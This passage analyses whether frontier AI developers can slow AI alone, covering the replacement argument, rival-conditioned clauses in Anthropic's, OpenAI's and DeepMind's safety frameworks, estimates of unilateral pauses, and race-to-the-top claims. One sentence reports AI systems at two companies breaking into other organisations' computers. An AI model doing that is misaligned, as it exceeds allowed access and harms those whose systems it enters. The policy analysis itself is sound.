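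Anthropic's argument relies more on the claim that others would take its place. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. In November, he again called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The worry about authoritarian powers is about who leads, so it could be a reason to build even if Anthropic's departure slowed the overall trend.

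The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow AI development without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is consistent with the market model, in which one buyer's departure has only a small effect. The view is also convenient for both companies, since each can cite the other as a reason not to slow down.

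Developers' statements changed in September 2026, when Amodei asked the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies need to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also expressed support, according to Alberto. The executives had now said both that they could not slow down alone and that they would like to slow down together. If both statements are sincere, the obstacle is coordination, and neither implies that the trend is beyond human control.

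Many of their employees seem to agree. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an appeal by 1,224 people at frontier AI companies, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down later and did not call for a change of pace now.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The companies also refer to their rivals in their safety policies. These policies are more informative than interviews because they set out in advance what a company will do, but most of the promises are voluntary and the company can rewrite them.

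In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic promised to hold back models that lacked the required safeguards, but a footnote allowed an exception. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little extra risk. This is the replacement argument applied to risk. Anthropic said that if it lowered its requirements, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

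OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar provisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that some safeguards help society only if all relevant developers use them, and that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

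In February 2026, Anthropic made rivals much more central to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

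An appendix sets out when Anthropic will hold back. The first two commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
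| All close competitors can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. It describes the case where a pause by one company would do that company the most harm and be least likely to slow the field. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it promises nothing definite.

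If every leading developer adopted these terms, either strong or weak safeguards could last across the group. Once all of them had strong safeguards, a company that fell short would have to stop until it caught up. But if they were close together and all had weak safeguards, neither commitment to delay would apply to anyone, and they could all continue. The policy therefore helps preserve cooperation but doesn't start it. It also requires strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. External evaluators working inside each company could supply some of it.

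### What happened when companies held back alone

Companies sometimes hold back without waiting for others. OpenAI halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones.

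*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these steps would achieve. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. If the company kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as law, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

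These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and from a group that wants a much stronger slowdown. They still count against the simplest version of the replacement argument, since even one company's short waiting period has some effect. They also show that a repeated two-week wait delays AI far more than a single six-week postponement, because the wait applies each time a new AI model could speed up research.

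If Anthropic started one training run six weeks late and all its later runs were delayed by the same amount, its largest run at any given date would use about 12% less compute, assuming threefold growth a year. If only one run were late, the company could return to its old schedule and the effect would disappear.

### The charge that the companies create the race together

Critics object that the companies' explanations are circular, since each company says it must continue because the others will, while its own decision to continue gives the others the same reason. Both sides can be partly right, because in the market model the five largest developers would have a much larger effect by leaving together than any one of them would have by leaving alone.

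Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued for slowing AI development in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote that people too readily treat AI as an unstoppable arms race, when societies have held back many technologies that looked valuable, including human cloning and some kinds of medical experiment. She also argued that "arms race" poorly describes a contest in which the prize might kill everyone. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off building weapons whatever the other does. But if building the technology first would destroy the winner too, neither side gains by hurrying, and a selfish developer who understood this would stop.

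Developers can reply that they don't consider disaster certain, and that they expect to be more careful than their rivals. This can justify joining a race, but only if joining doesn't make everyone more reckless. Suppose a rival working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, the newcomer lowers the overall risk to 15%. But if competition also adds ten percentage points to both figures, the overall risk is 25%, higher than the 20% if the newcomer had stayed out.

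Other critics think a safety-minded company makes the race more acceptable. The commentator Liron Shapira said of Anthropic, "if they’re building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted by Albergotti (2025) in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the idea that the race is inevitable and argues that regulation can change what companies find profitable. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public while winning the race that Amodei warned about.

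Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem, so it doesn't deny that companies act jointly, but it argues that the remedy must be joint too. This defence is more convincing when a company supports rules that would cost it money, as Amodei has done by asking for mandatory testing and legal limits on the use of new models in AI research. The defence would be weaker if Anthropic opposed such rules once they were close to becoming law.

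### Replaceable on speed, influential on safety

Anthropic says that pausing its own work would not stop AI, but also that its example makes the whole industry safer, and these claims seem to conflict. Amodei calls the second effect a "race to the top". When candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei believes that Anthropic can in this way make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist.

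The two claims can both be true, because a company can be easy to replace as a buyer of chips but hard to replace as a source of safety research. If Anthropic gives up chips, other companies can buy many of them. But if it publishes a safety method that nobody else would have developed, Anthropic and its rivals can all use it.

There is some evidence that developers influence each other's safety practices. Soon after Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', Altman announced that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. But both companies had recently had AI systems break into other organisations' computers, so OpenAI might have done this anyway. Influence can also weaken safety practices. When Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026, Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make a commitment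 that Anthropic could not.

The same channels also spread capabilities. Employees, customers and investors who notice a company's safety practices also notice its products, and rivals copied ChatGPT and o1 within months. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. This admission goes against Anthropic's interest and contradicts any claim that a leading developer has no effect on speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. Since Amodei also says that the method works to some extent for companies that are behind, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed.

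How much harm that speed does depends on when it occurs. Amodei wants extra time for safety work now, but thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Amodei compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. On this view, a one-time push in 2021 or 2023 did little harm. It started the important period earlier but did not shorten it, although governments lost some time to prepare.

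A lasting increase in the growth rate is different, because it shortens the important period itself. Amodei says AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, including at Anthropic. The argument for having been at the frontier in 2023 therefore doesn't justify moving at full speed now, and Amodei partly accepts this in calling for a slowdown.
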